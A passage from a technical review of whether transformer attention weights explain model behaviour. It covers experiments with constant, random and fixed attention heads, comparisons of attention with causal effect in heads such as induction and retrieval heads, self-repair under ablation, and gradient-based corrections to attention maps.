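| CoLA (is the sentence grammatical?) | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 | 58% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 40% |
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 25% |

Part-of-speech tagging stays at 0.93, but it scores 0.87 even without attention, presumably because many words nearly always belong to the same part of speech. Attention therefore adds only 0.06 on this task. CoLA's score, a correlation for which guessing gives 0, falls by a third. MNLI's score falls by only 0.09, but that is three-quarters of what attention contributed. The average drop of 8% therefore understates the importance of choosing the weights.

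The two tasks that compare sentences kept the smallest share of the benefit. Shuffling attention weights in recurrent models produced the same difference between tasks with one text and tasks with two. The MRPC figure is approximate because the whole benefit is 0.05, small enough for rounding to affect the share.

Constant matrices work as well as they do partly because many heads' attention patterns hardly vary between inputs. In about 90% of this model's constant matrices, each token attended mostly to itself or its neighbours, and about 40% put most of their weight on the markers at the start and end of the input. Matrices averaged over the MNLI texts worked just as well on the other tasks. Simple patterns not based on the model's own attention, such as weights that decline with distance, did much worse on most tasks.

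The classifier may also have compensated for some of the damage. It used vectors from every layer, and it was trained with the constant matrices in place, so it could learn to use whatever information remained. A small drop in performance therefore doesn't show that the original classifier would have made the same predictions with constant attention.

#### Better models lost more

Hassid and colleagues found that, across their six models, those with the highest original scores tended to lose the largest share of their scores when using constant matrices. For RoBERTa, their figures give an average loss of 9% for the base version and 12% for the large one. Larger and better models should have lost the least if extra capacity made attention dispensable.

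This is evidence against a simple link between higher capacity and less use of attention, though it comes from only six models. The large version also has 384 heads in 24 layers, while the smaller one has 144 in 12, so small errors from the constant matrices can build up over more layers. Some of its extra loss may come from this buildup rather than from a greater need for attention.

Performance fell more on filling in missing words than on the other tasks. The base models' log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, which means their perplexity rose by a factor of about 3 to 4 if the logarithms are natural. The models had been pretrained on this task, and Hassid and colleagues suspected that they were too specialised in it to adapt to the change. ELECTRA, which was pretrained on a different task, had a rise of only 0.44, but it was much worse at filling in words to begin with, so it had less room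 to get worse. Models that learn to predict words with fixed attention from the start provide a better test.

### Random queries and keys

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained two such models. In Frozen-QK, the query and key matrices keep their random starting values while all other parameters are trained. In MixiT, a random matrix that is the same for every input replaces the attention weights. Its entries can be negative, so they are not attention weights in the usual sense, but they still mix information between positions.

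Despite the paper's title, the attention in Frozen-QK is not simply random. The score between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on the vectors there as well as on the frozen matrices:

$$q_i \cdot k_j = h_i^\top \left(W_Q^\top W_K\right) h_j$$

Suppose each vector is a single number and the frozen part in the brackets is 0.5. Two vectors of 1 then get a score of 0.5. Training can't change the 0.5, but it can change the vectors to 2 and 3, which raises the score to 3. The model can therefore still learn attention patterns by adjusting its embeddings and earlier layers, whereas MixiT cannot learn them.

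| Task | Standard transformer | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikitext, log perplexity (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu, log perplexity (lower is better) | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |
| Retrieval | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Repeated look-up | 100% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Checking brackets of one type | 95.8% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
| Yelp (sentiment) | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |

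In language modelling, Frozen-QK's perplexity was about a third higher than the standard model's on Wikitext and 12% higher on Fineweb-edu, a collection of educational web pages. MixiT's perplexity was 2.6 times the standard model's on Wikitext and 2.8 times on Fineweb-edu. The best MixiT language models had only 12 layers and the texts were 256 tokens long, so these results are weak evidence about models that work with long documents.

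#### Induction heads

In the retrieval task, the model sees up to 30 key-value pairs, followed by one of the keys again, and has to output that key's value. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token after it.

Dong and colleagues found that an induction circuit still forms in Frozen-QK. A head in the first layer attends from each token to the previous one, so the vector at each value also contains information about its key. When a key appears again at the end, a head in the second layer attends to the value whose vector contains that key's information. In one of their examples, the model receives 83 again and retrieves 256, the token that had followed it earlier. So an attention layer with random parameters can still produce a heatmap that points to the answer.

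The researchers also proved that one Frozen-QK layer, with frozen random queries and keys followed by a feed-forward network, can approximate any continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs to any desired accuracy. A function on sequences is causal if its output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones. The proof starts from the known result that ordinary transformers can approximate such functions, and extends it to random attention patterns by treating each head as one random feature among many.

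The theorem holds only if the layer has information about position, which the proof's formula for the attention patterns leaves out. Without it, swapping the first two tokens would not change the output at the third position, so the layer couldn't even learn to copy the first token to the third position. The trained models do encode position. The theorem also sets no limit on the number of heads and doesn't show that training would find the right solution. The trained induction heads are better evidence on whether training would find it.

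#### Where random mixing fails

A small example shows why MixiT does poorly at retrieval. Suppose key A has the value 7 and key B has the value 3. Ordinary attention can put its weight on the 7 if the question is about A and on the 3 if it is about B. A fixed pattern gives the same mixture for both questions. If each value has a weight of 0.5, the result is 5, and it would still be 5 if the values were swapped.

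Uneven weights help distinguish the order of the values. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the values 7 and 3 average to 5.4, while 3 and 7 average to 4.6. But 5 and 6 also average to 5.4, so the model needs a second head with different weights to tell all such cases apart. With 30 pairs, the vector at the last position would have to carry all the values, and a feed-forward network would have to pick out the right one.

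Dong and colleagues argue that MixiT can't represent this kind of function because its mixing step is linear. The mixing step alone can't, but the feed-forward networks are nonlinear. For texts of a fixed length, a model with enough heads and wide enough vectors could in principle carry every token forward and select among them afterwards. The failure therefore seems to come from the model's size and training, which makes it relevant to capacity, since other parameters can replace learned attention here only in very large numbers. Consistent with this, MixiT's retrieval accuracy fell quickly as the number of pairs grew, and giving it more heads improved its accuracy on addition and brackets.

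The tasks on which MixiT does well don't require this kind of selection. A review usually contains many signs of its sentiment, and a model can check brackets of a single type by counting.

Learned attention can help a model memorise, but the benefit is hidden when models are large enough to reach perfect accuracy without it. Dong and colleagues trained a standard transformer, Frozen-QK and MixiT to memorise about 262,000 random pairs. With enough parameters, all three reached 100% accuracy. When the models were smaller, the standard transformer still reached 100%, but Frozen-QK reached only 69% and MixiT 67%. Freezing the queries and keys removed just 8% of the trainable parameters. Freezing the feed-forward networks instead lowered accuracy to 19%, though it also removed half of the trainable parameters.

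### Fixed patterns that can learn

MixiT is handicapped by an attention pattern that is both random and fixed. In *Deconstructing Attention*, Xue, Moosavi and Aletras (2025) tested models whose pattern can be learned but doesn't depend on the input text. These models compute attention weights from a stand-in sequence, either random vectors or a fixed piece of text, and apply the resulting pattern to every input. All the models in the table have about 500 million parameters.

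| Attention | Average accuracy on seven comprehension tasks | Wikitext perplexity | Accuracy on the last word of a passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 51.9% | 38.1 | 22.9% |
| Fixed pattern from a text | 50.0% | 79.1 | 1.4% |
| Fixed pattern from random vectors | 48.0% | 84.8 | 1.3% |
| Weights computed from the input's original word embeddings | 49.4% | 79.9 | 3.3% |
| No mixing between positions | 40.0% | 993.5 | 0.0% |
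| Fixed pattern from a text in every other layer, standard in the rest | 52.6% | 38.5 | 20.3% |

On the comprehension tasks, models with fixed patterns kept over 92% of the standard model's accuracy. But guessing scores 39.9%, so they kept only about two-thirds to five-sixths of the improvement over guessing. Their perplexity was more than double the standard model's, and they almost never predicted the last word of a passage correctly. These models learned to predict words with fixed attention from the start, so a failure to adapt can't explain their worse results. Specialisation is therefore less likely to fully explain the earlier drop in performance at filling in missing words, although the two tasks differ.

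The result in the fourth row is harder to predict. The model's attention weights vary with the input, but every layer computes them from the original words rather than from the output of earlier layers. This model did hardly better than those with fixed patterns. Induction heads may explain why. An induction head has to match the current token against information that an earlier layer has moved to the next position, which weights computed from the words alone can't do.

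Without any mixing, the comprehension score was no better than guessing. Using standard attention in every other layer almost restored the original perplexity. So a language model seems to need input-dependent attention somewhere, but not in every layer.

### How models adapt to fixed heads

In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) used the average matrices of Hassid and colleagues during the training of left-to-right language models. They chose the 25% of heads whose attention weights varied least between texts, fixed each at its average pattern, and continued training everything else. The main model has 124 million parameters and 144 heads. The table shows how its final perplexity depended on when they fixed the heads, compared with a model that kept ordinary attention throughout.

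| Share of training completed when the heads were fixed | Rise in final perplexity |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0.72% |
| 50% | 0.66% |
| 75% | 0.94% |
| 100% | 8.17% |

Fixing the heads did about twelve times as much damage when no training remained as when half remained. Heads at the end of training may be harder to replace, but most of the difference seems to come from the other parameters adapting. Fixing the heads at the halfway point immediately raised perplexity by about 5.1%, but the other parameters made up for most of this by the end of training, when the gap was below 0.7%.

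Heads can also compensate for one another without retraining. At the halfway point, fixing one of the least variable heads raised perplexity by 0.058% on average. Fixing 36 heads together raised it by 5.1%, well above the total of about 2% from adding up 36 such individual effects.

Once the model could adapt, the exact pattern mattered little. When Li and colleagues fixed 25% of the heads, each of the five kinds of pattern they tried, including random ones, raised the final perplexity by between 0.66% and 0.78%. In a separate set of runs, removing the same heads raised it by 0.81%, while fixing them raised it by about 0.66%. Much of the tolerance for fixed patterns therefore comes from choosing heads the model could nearly do without. Choosing heads at random almost doubled the increase in perplexity.

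Model size made little difference. With texts of about 8,000 tokens, fixing the attention weights in a quarter of the heads made results 0.58% worse in the 124-million-parameter model and 0.51% worse in a model with a billion parameters. Fixing half of the heads made them 2.06% and 2.03% worse. The result for the larger model comes from a single training run, but it gives no sign that a model with eight times the parameters depends much less on learned attention weights.

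Models could still retrieve information when only some of their heads were fixed. Li and colleagues fixed a quarter of a model's heads, leaving the rest able to respond to the input, unlike any part of MixiT's attention. They trained the model to look up values among eight pairs and then tested it with 64. It got 54% right, compared with 26% for a model with ordinary attention. The advantage varied a lot between runs, and it did not appear consistently when the researchers fixed the heads of a model that had already learned the task.

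For an existing model, the most relevant test changes its attention weights without retraining it. In Qwen3-4B, an open language model with 4 billion parameters, fixing 10% of the attention heads lowered average accuracy on five tasks by 0.4 points. Fixing 20% lowered it by 1.8 points, and fixing 30% lowered it by 4.8. With 30% fixed, accuracy on yes-or-no questions about a passage fell from 84.5% to 73.1%, while accuracy on everyday physical reasoning fell only from 74.9% to 73.6%.

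### Needed weights and faithful weights

Hassid and colleagues suggested that their results might contribute to the debate about attention as explanation. The results bear on the dependence claim because if a model gives the same answer when its attention weights are replaced with their averages, that answer didn't depend on how its attention differed from the average. But showing this for an existing model requires experiments without retraining, and average accuracy doesn't show it for any single answer.

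The results are much less relevant to the ranking claim. Suppose a head always attends to the previous word. Its constant matrix would be a perfect substitute for weights computed afresh for each text. A heatmap that highlights the previous word would still correctly show where the head gets its information, but it couldn't explain why two texts received different predictions, because it would look the same for both.

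Conversely, a model may need its input-dependent weights even though they highlight the wrong tokens. In the experiment by Bai and colleagues, the attention layer encoded a review's sentiment in which meaningless letter it attended to. Averaging those weights over all reviews would remove that information and make many predictions wrong, so learned attention would appear essential in this test.

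## In large language models, does attention track causal effect?

Attention weights track causal effect closely in some attention heads and hardly at all in others, so the weights alone do not show how much the output depends on a heavily weighted token. Causal effect here means how much the output changes when researchers alter something inside the model and let the rest run as usual. The agreement is best in heads that copy text from earlier in the input. Most of the models in these experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, probably far fewer than today's leading models have.

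### By layer and by head

*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) compared attention mass with causal effect for all 448 heads of Laya, an encoder with 421 million parameters. Laya answers a multiple-choice question about a text in one pass, without generating text. Each option consists of a marker token, a name and a one-sentence description, and the model computes one score at each marker.

To find out whether Laya relied on the names or the descriptions, the researchers moved each name onto another option's description. In 66.9% of 320 such questions, a fine-tuned version of Laya followed the name rather than the description. They then used attention knockout in layers 14 to 17, out of 28, to stop each marker from attending to its own option's name, which reduced the share to 16.2%. Accuracy on the unaltered questions barely changed (from 90.3% to 90.0%), presumably because the names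 and descriptions there lead to the same answer.

The researchers repeated the knockout in 13 windows of four layers each. It tended to have a larger effect in windows where the markers attended more to the names, with a rank correlation of 0.73. Attention is thus a fair guide to causal effect here, though neighbouring windows share two layers, so there are fewer than 13 independent observations. However, although layers 5 and 6 were among those with the most attention to the names, blocking this attention in windows before layer 14 had much less effect.

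To test the effect of removing a single head, the researchers replaced the head's output with its average and measured how far the name's lead over the description shrank. A head's attention to the names was essentially uncorrelated with this effect (correlation 0.01, interval −0.08 to 0.11).

Three things probably contributed to this result. First, the attention figure includes only attention from the markers to the names, whereas replacing a head's output removes everything the head does at every position. Second, most heads had almost no effect. Only 21 changed the name's lead, which averaged 7.5 units, by more than one unit, so the ranking of the other 427 may be largely noise. Third, the heads overlap in function. No single head lowered the share of answers that followed the name by more than 8.8 points, while blocking the attention itself in four layers lowered it by about 51. The correlation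 of 0.01 therefore doesn't mean that attention to the names was irrelevant.

Laya also has a clear case of heavy attention with no visible effect. In the last layer, the markers gave 32.6% of their attention to the text that the question was about, but blocking their attention to that text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The model can hardly answer questions about a text without using it, so the information must have arrived through other tokens or through the two attention layers that follow the encoder.

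### Heavy attention in the wrong layers

Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, found that attention was a misleading guide to causal effect even when examined layer by layer. They compressed a passage into a single vector by adjusting the vector until a language model could reproduce the passage from it. Putting this vector before the original passage in HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation, lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 61.9% to about 41% (random guessing would score 25%).

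The compressed vector attracted 20% to 60% of the attention in some layers, so one might blame those layers for the damage. Tarasov and colleagues tested this by blocking attention to the vector in three ways:

| Where they blocked attention to the vector | Effect on HellaSwag accuracy |
|---|---|
| One late layer, where the vector received the most attention | Almost none |
| The first layer, then the first two, and so on | Back to normal after the first several layers |
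| The last layer, then the last two, and so on | Little improvement until the blocking reached the early layers |

Accuracy recovered in the second test even though the late layers could still attend to the vector, and the damage remained in the third test even though they could not. The late layers' heavy attention to the vector was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for the damage. Results were similar in two smaller language models, Pythia-1.4B and SmolLM2-1.7B.

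A vector built this way is unlike anything in ordinary text, so the experiment doesn't show how often attention weights are misleading in normal use. The late layers may have used the vector as an attention sink, in which case the large weights would have meant little.

### A case from number theory

In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, Konda (2026) compared attention with causal effect position by position. The model is a two-layer transformer with about 500,000 parameters. It takes a list of 128 numbers as input, instead of text. The numbers are computed from an elliptic curve, a type of equation, and the model classifies a property of the curve called rank as 0 or 1 with about 99% accuracy.

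Konda measured causal effect by activation patching, which means copying the internal vector at one position from a run on one curve into a run on another. The effect is the share of the difference between the two outputs that the copy restores. The table shows averages over 200 pairs of curves, alongside the attention weights of one head in the first layer.

| Position in the list | Share of the difference restored | Attention weight |
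|---|---|---|
| 31 | 0.034 | under 0.01 |
| 13 | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| 19 | 0.022 | 0.029 |
| 7 | 0.018 | 0.069 |
| 47 | 0.018 | under 0.01 |
| 11 | under 0.01 | 0.101 |

Position 31 had the largest effect but almost no attention. Position 11 had the most attention of those listed, but it was not among the ten positions with the largest effects.

The heatmap still showed what kind of input mattered, though not which particular inputs mattered most. All the positions in the table are prime numbers, and the entries at other positions can be worked out from those at the primes. Konda trained 50 models, and 198 of their 200 first-layer heads attended more to prime positions than to the rest. Seven of the ten positions with the largest effects were prime.

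The mismatch may be smaller than it appears in the table. The layer's three other heads might attend to position 31. Patching position 11 also leaves in place ten later entries that depend on the same number (at 22, 33 and so on), while patching position 31 leaves only three. But this redundancy can't be the whole explanation, because position 13 has eight such entries and still had the second-largest effect.

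### Raising attention on purpose

If attention to certain words helps a model, increasing it might improve the model's predictions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* tested this for function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation marks), based on the idea that they pass information along a sentence. The researchers added a constant $\delta$ to the attention score of every function token before the softmax, in all layers and heads.

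With $\delta = 2$, the average attention weight on function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. The researchers then measured how much performance fell with distance, in percentage points. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by up to 2.8 points at short distances and got worse by up to 1.5 at longer ones, for a net effect of about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points.

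These results have several limits. The researchers confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90. Each LLaMA result comes from two random seeds, and no model had more than 3.5 billion parameters. The rise was also modest, since adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 before normalization. More fundamentally, adding the same amount to the scores in every head can help some heads and disrupt others, so a model's failure to improve with extra attention doesn't show that the attention it already had was unimportant.

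The paper also argues that how quickly average attention falls with distance does not predict how well a model retrieves facts, but its figures don't clearly support this. Each test gave a model four facts and checked whether it ranked the right name above the other three, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. With the fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Average attention at that distance had fallen by 82% in OPT and 90% in LLaMA, so the model whose attention fell less did better. Both models improved as the distance grew, although their attention fell, and this is better evidence for the paper's claim. But the spacing between the facts also changed, so this result is hard to interpret too.

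### Learned weights over layers

A related result concerns weights over a model's earlier layers rather than over tokens. Some newer models replace the plain sum in the residual stream with a weighted average of earlier layers' outputs. These weights also come from a softmax, so it is just as tempting to interpret them the way one would an attention map.

Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, studied a model of this type with 600 million parameters. The model groups its 28 layers into blocks, and each attention or feed-forward part sets how much it takes from the original embedding, from finished blocks and from the current block. The task was to look up a value in a short list and pick it from four options. Javadov removed one source at a time, rescaled the remaining weights, and measured how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell.

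| Source | Weight in attention parts | Fall when removed there | Weight in feed-forward parts | Fall when removed there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original embedding | 0.195 | 0.13 | 0.228 | 6.38 |
| Most recent finished block | 0.099 | 0.02 | 0.085 | 0.06 |
| Older blocks | 0.368 | 1.89 | 0.083 | −0.19 |
| Current block | 0.338 | 2.44 | 0.603 | 1.25 |

Javadov describes this as a sharp dissociation between weight and importance. The sizes do disagree badly. In the feed-forward parts, the embedding has less than half the current block's weight but five times its effect. But ranking the sources by weight gives nearly the same order as ranking them by effect, with only the top two swapped in both kinds of part.

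The comparison is also uneven because the weights were measured at the final token and averaged over correctly answered examples, while the removals seem to have applied throughout the text. The results come from one trained model that answered only 54% of the questions correctly.

### Induction heads

Attention does much better with induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. Researchers identify them by their attention pattern alone. They feed the model a random sequence of $N$ tokens twice in a row and check whether, during the second copy, a head attends to the token that came next in the first. The induction score in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) is the average weight on that token:

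$$\text{induction score} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{t=1}^{N-1} A_{N+t,\,t+1}$$

In the sequence A B C D E A B C D E, an induction head at the second B (position 7) should attend to the first C (position 3). A score of 1 means the head always puts all its attention weight on the right token.

Ablation tests whether heads affect the output, which the score does not directly measure. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such a test on artificial sequences whose structure the model had to infer from the prompt. Setting the output of all induction heads to zero reduced the performance of models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance. A model with 3 billion parameters stayed above chance but did much worse than before. Removing the same number of other heads, chosen at random, had little or no effect.

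Attention tracks causal effect well for heads as a group but less well for individual heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and removed the head with the highest induction score from each. This impaired copying, but removing the feed-forward network in the same layer impaired it about as much or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70m, the copying score fell by 1.41 without the head and by 2.16 without the feed-forward network. Models whose top head had a higher induction score tended to gain more from context, but with only eight models the correlation of 0.57 was not statistically significant (p = 0.139).

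Which heads matter also depends on the task. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output represents the task that a set of examples demonstrates. Removing function-vector heads did more harm when a model had to learn a task from a few examples, while removing induction heads did more harm to the prediction of tokens late in a long text. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three further kinds of model. A high induction score is therefore evidence that a head helps with repetition, but not that it matters for other tasks.

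A sharply focused attention pattern is even weaker evidence of causal effect if nobody knows what the head does. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) compares two first-layer heads in a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Their attention was equally concentrated, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none.

### Retrieval heads

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy facts out of long documents. They hid a sentence in up to 50,000 tokens of unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence could answer. A head's retrieval score was the fraction of answer tokens for which the head put its highest attention weight on the same token in the hidden sentence as the model produced it. A head that did this for nine tokens of a ten-token answer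 scored 0.9.

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. When Wu and colleagues removed the 50 highest-scoring heads, every model they tested fell below 50 on the retrieval test, whereas removing 50 random heads lowered scores much less. The models still wrote fluently but made things up. When asked for the best thing to do in San Francisco, one model recommended the beach, although the hidden sentence said it was eating a sandwich in Dolores Park. On questions about recent news articles, removing retrieval heads from a 7-billion-parameter model lowered its F1 by up to 23.1%, while removing random heads had no significant effect.

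The attention of these heads also helped explain individual failures. When the model made up an answer, the heads mostly attended to the first token, the usual attention sink. When it copied the wrong sentence, they attended to the wrong part of the document. A faithful attention map should identify where a wrong answer came from, as these did.

The agreement is good partly because of how Wu and colleagues chose the heads. Their retrieval score requires the most attended token to be the one the model is about to write, so it selects heads whose weights and outputs probably correspond. A map averaged over all heads also includes heads that don't meet this requirement.

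A later study, *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads* (2024), also found that removing high-scoring heads hurt long-context question answering more than removing random ones. However, *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score can miss heads that retrieve by meaning, for example when the answer paraphrases the source.

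In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026), a model had to count how often something occurred in a long text. When the researchers removed the four heads that spread the most attention over the relevant items, the model got 7% of the counts right, compared with an average of 15% when they removed other heads. This is consistent with the attention pattern. However, the researchers had to exclude one head from the controls because removing it had led to repetition on all 100 inputs, so a head can evidently be indispensable for reasons unrelated to retrieval.

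### What the pattern leaves out

An attention pattern shows which positions a head reads from. It doesn't show what the head reads there or why it chose those positions.

*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model from 2024. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh", with a weight of 0.87. A head in an earlier layer had copied information about Zambia to the position of "a" from an earlier mention of chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. The later head seems to respond to places that don't belong together, and nothing about the word "a" itself explains the weight.

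The researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", and the weight fell to 0.08. When they substituted each of 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27. The heatmap highlighted the correct position, but a reader who took the word there as the explanation would be misled.

The same head may also do unrelated things in different texts. Luger and colleagues describe a head that attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776, from "ability" to "interpret" in a word split into two tokens, and from one line break to the previous one. Another head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme, and then copies the line break. The attention map shows that the two positions are linked, but it doesn't show the rhyme or what the head copied.

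### Tracing attention scores to features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a way to explain why a head attends where it does. Their method first breaks down the vector at each position into features, which are directions that tend to stand for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". A separate network learns these features from the model's activations. If feature $a$ has strength $f_a(i)$ at position $i$ and direction $u_a$, the attention score before the softmax is approximately

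$$q_i \cdot k_j \approx \sum_a \sum_b f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; u_a^\top W_{QK}\, u_b$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, one at the position that attends and one at the position it attends to. The full formula also has terms for constants and for whatever the features fail to capture. If two features have strengths 2 and 3 and the head's matrix gives their pair a value of 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. If another pair subtracts 1, the score is 2.

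Kamath and colleagues applied this method to a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. Claude 3.5 Haiku attended to the correct option, B, and answered "B". An attention map can't explain why the model attended to B. The new method showed that the relevant heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the tokens of option B. Reducing this feature on option B and adding it to another option changed the model's answer.

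In another example, the model judged whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and a different group did so when they didn't. Changing the features so that these heads processed "yellow" as "red" shifted attention from the first group to the second and flipped the answer from yes to no. Both groups link the same two positions, so a map averaged over heads could look much the same for either answer, even though the answer depended on which heads were attending.

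The method explains scores better than it explains weights, because the softmax makes each position's weight depend on every position's score. If three positions have scores of 2, 0 and 0, the first receives 79% of the attention. If the second position's score rises to 2, the first receives 47%, although its own score and the features behind it haven't changed. The researchers have no automatic way to find the features that reduce attention to other positions. They also couldn't fully trace how the "correct answer" feature arose, because too much of that step lay outside the features they had found.

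*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* both look for small sets of directions that cause a head to attend to a token. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) broke down the parameters of a small language model and found that the resulting parts of its attention layers typically spanned several heads. Even attending to the previous token involved several heads. If this is common, comparing attention with causal effect one head at a time may often be the wrong test.

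### When other parts of the model compensate

Ablation can also mislead, even without the programming errors that Huang found. If later parts of a model make up for a missing head, the output changes little, so a head that contributed a lot looks unimportant.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, observed this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing factual statements. They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's output itself adds to the score of the predicted token. The ablation effect is how much that score changes when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the ablation effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since it also includes any damage to later layers.

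In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 caused attention layer 20 to contribute more to the answer. Some later feed-forward layers that normally lower the score of the predicted token also lowered it less. The model had been trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so its ability to compensate did not come from practice with missing parts.

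Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single heads in several model families. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so ablation measures less than half of the head's contribution.

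Some of this repair needs no reaction from any other head. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number that grows with its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by less and every remaining contribution counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, the correct token's score changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) \times \text{original score} \;+\; \frac{S}{S'} \times \text{change in direct effect}$$

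Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and the divisor ratio is 1.02. The score then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale hides more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this mechanism might account for about 30% of self-repair. The total amount of self-repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded a head's original contribution, so one can't simply apply a standard correction.

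Attention and ablation may also disagree for single heads because other heads compensate for the one removed. A head can attend to a word and pass on useful information, yet removing it may change almost nothing. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025), removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B hardly affected the model's ability to detect repeated patterns, but removing more than three effectively disabled that ability. Wu and colleagues similarly found that after they removed the strongest retrieval heads, weaker ones could still recover part of a hidden sentence.

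One remedy is to stop other heads from reacting. When Kamath and colleagues froze the attention patterns of the heads they weren't changing, they needed to alter fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. Another is to remove heads in groups, but large groups also have other functions. In Laya, removing the 80 heads with the largest effects cut the share of answers that followed a misplaced name from 75.0% to 29.4% on question types the researchers hadn't used to choose the heads. It also cut accuracy on unaltered questions from 90.3% to 41.9%. Blocking only the attention from the markers to the names had produced a larger effect without that loss of accuracy, so knockout is the better test of whether a particular link in an attention map matters.

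## Can attention be corrected or trained into a faithful explanation?

Attention weights can be part of a fairly faithful explanation, but few remedies make the weights themselves faithful. Some researchers leave the model unchanged and combine its attention weights with gradients, value vectors or the measured effects of removing words. Others train the model differently so that its weights are less likely to be misleading. The evidence from large language models is stronger for the first approach, because researchers have mostly tried the second on small text classifiers.

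### Attention times gradient

The simplest correction multiplies each attention weight by the gradient of the output $y$ with respect to that weight:

$$\text{score}_t = \alpha_t \cdot \frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_t}$$

In the three-token example, this is the token's contribution, its weight times its value $s_t$. The product did well in ranked erasure and rarely failed the violation test, probably because it includes the value and the sign, which raw attention lacks.

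This product predicts the effect of setting a weight to zero and leaving the others unchanged. If the other weights are rescaled, the relevant gradient is $\alpha_t(s_t - y)$, taken with respect to the token's score $e_t$ before the softmax. Dividing this gradient by $1 - \alpha_t$ gives the exact fall in the output.

| Token | Weight | Value | Attention × gradient | $\alpha_t(s_t - y)$ | Fall in output after removal and rescaling |
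|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.07 | −0.19 | −0.63 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −1.0 | −0.10 | −0.14 | −0.15 |

Token 1's value is positive but below the average, so the token supports the output by the first measure and opposes it by the second. Anyone who reports a gradient-corrected heatmap therefore has to specify which kind of removal it should predict.

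Both results are exact only because the output here is the weighted average itself. Suppose instead that the model caps its output at 1. If two tokens each have a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the average is 4 and the output is 1. A tiny change in either weight leaves the output at 1, so both tokens score zero, although setting both weights to zero would lower the output to 0.

### A model simple enough to solve

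Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what several explanation methods measure in a transformer with one attention layer and a linear output. With a single head, the gradient with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of word $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t W_v^\top W_\ell^\top + \frac{\alpha_t}{\sqrt{d}}\; W_\ell\Big(v_t - \sum_s \alpha_s v_s\Big)\, W_k^\top q$$

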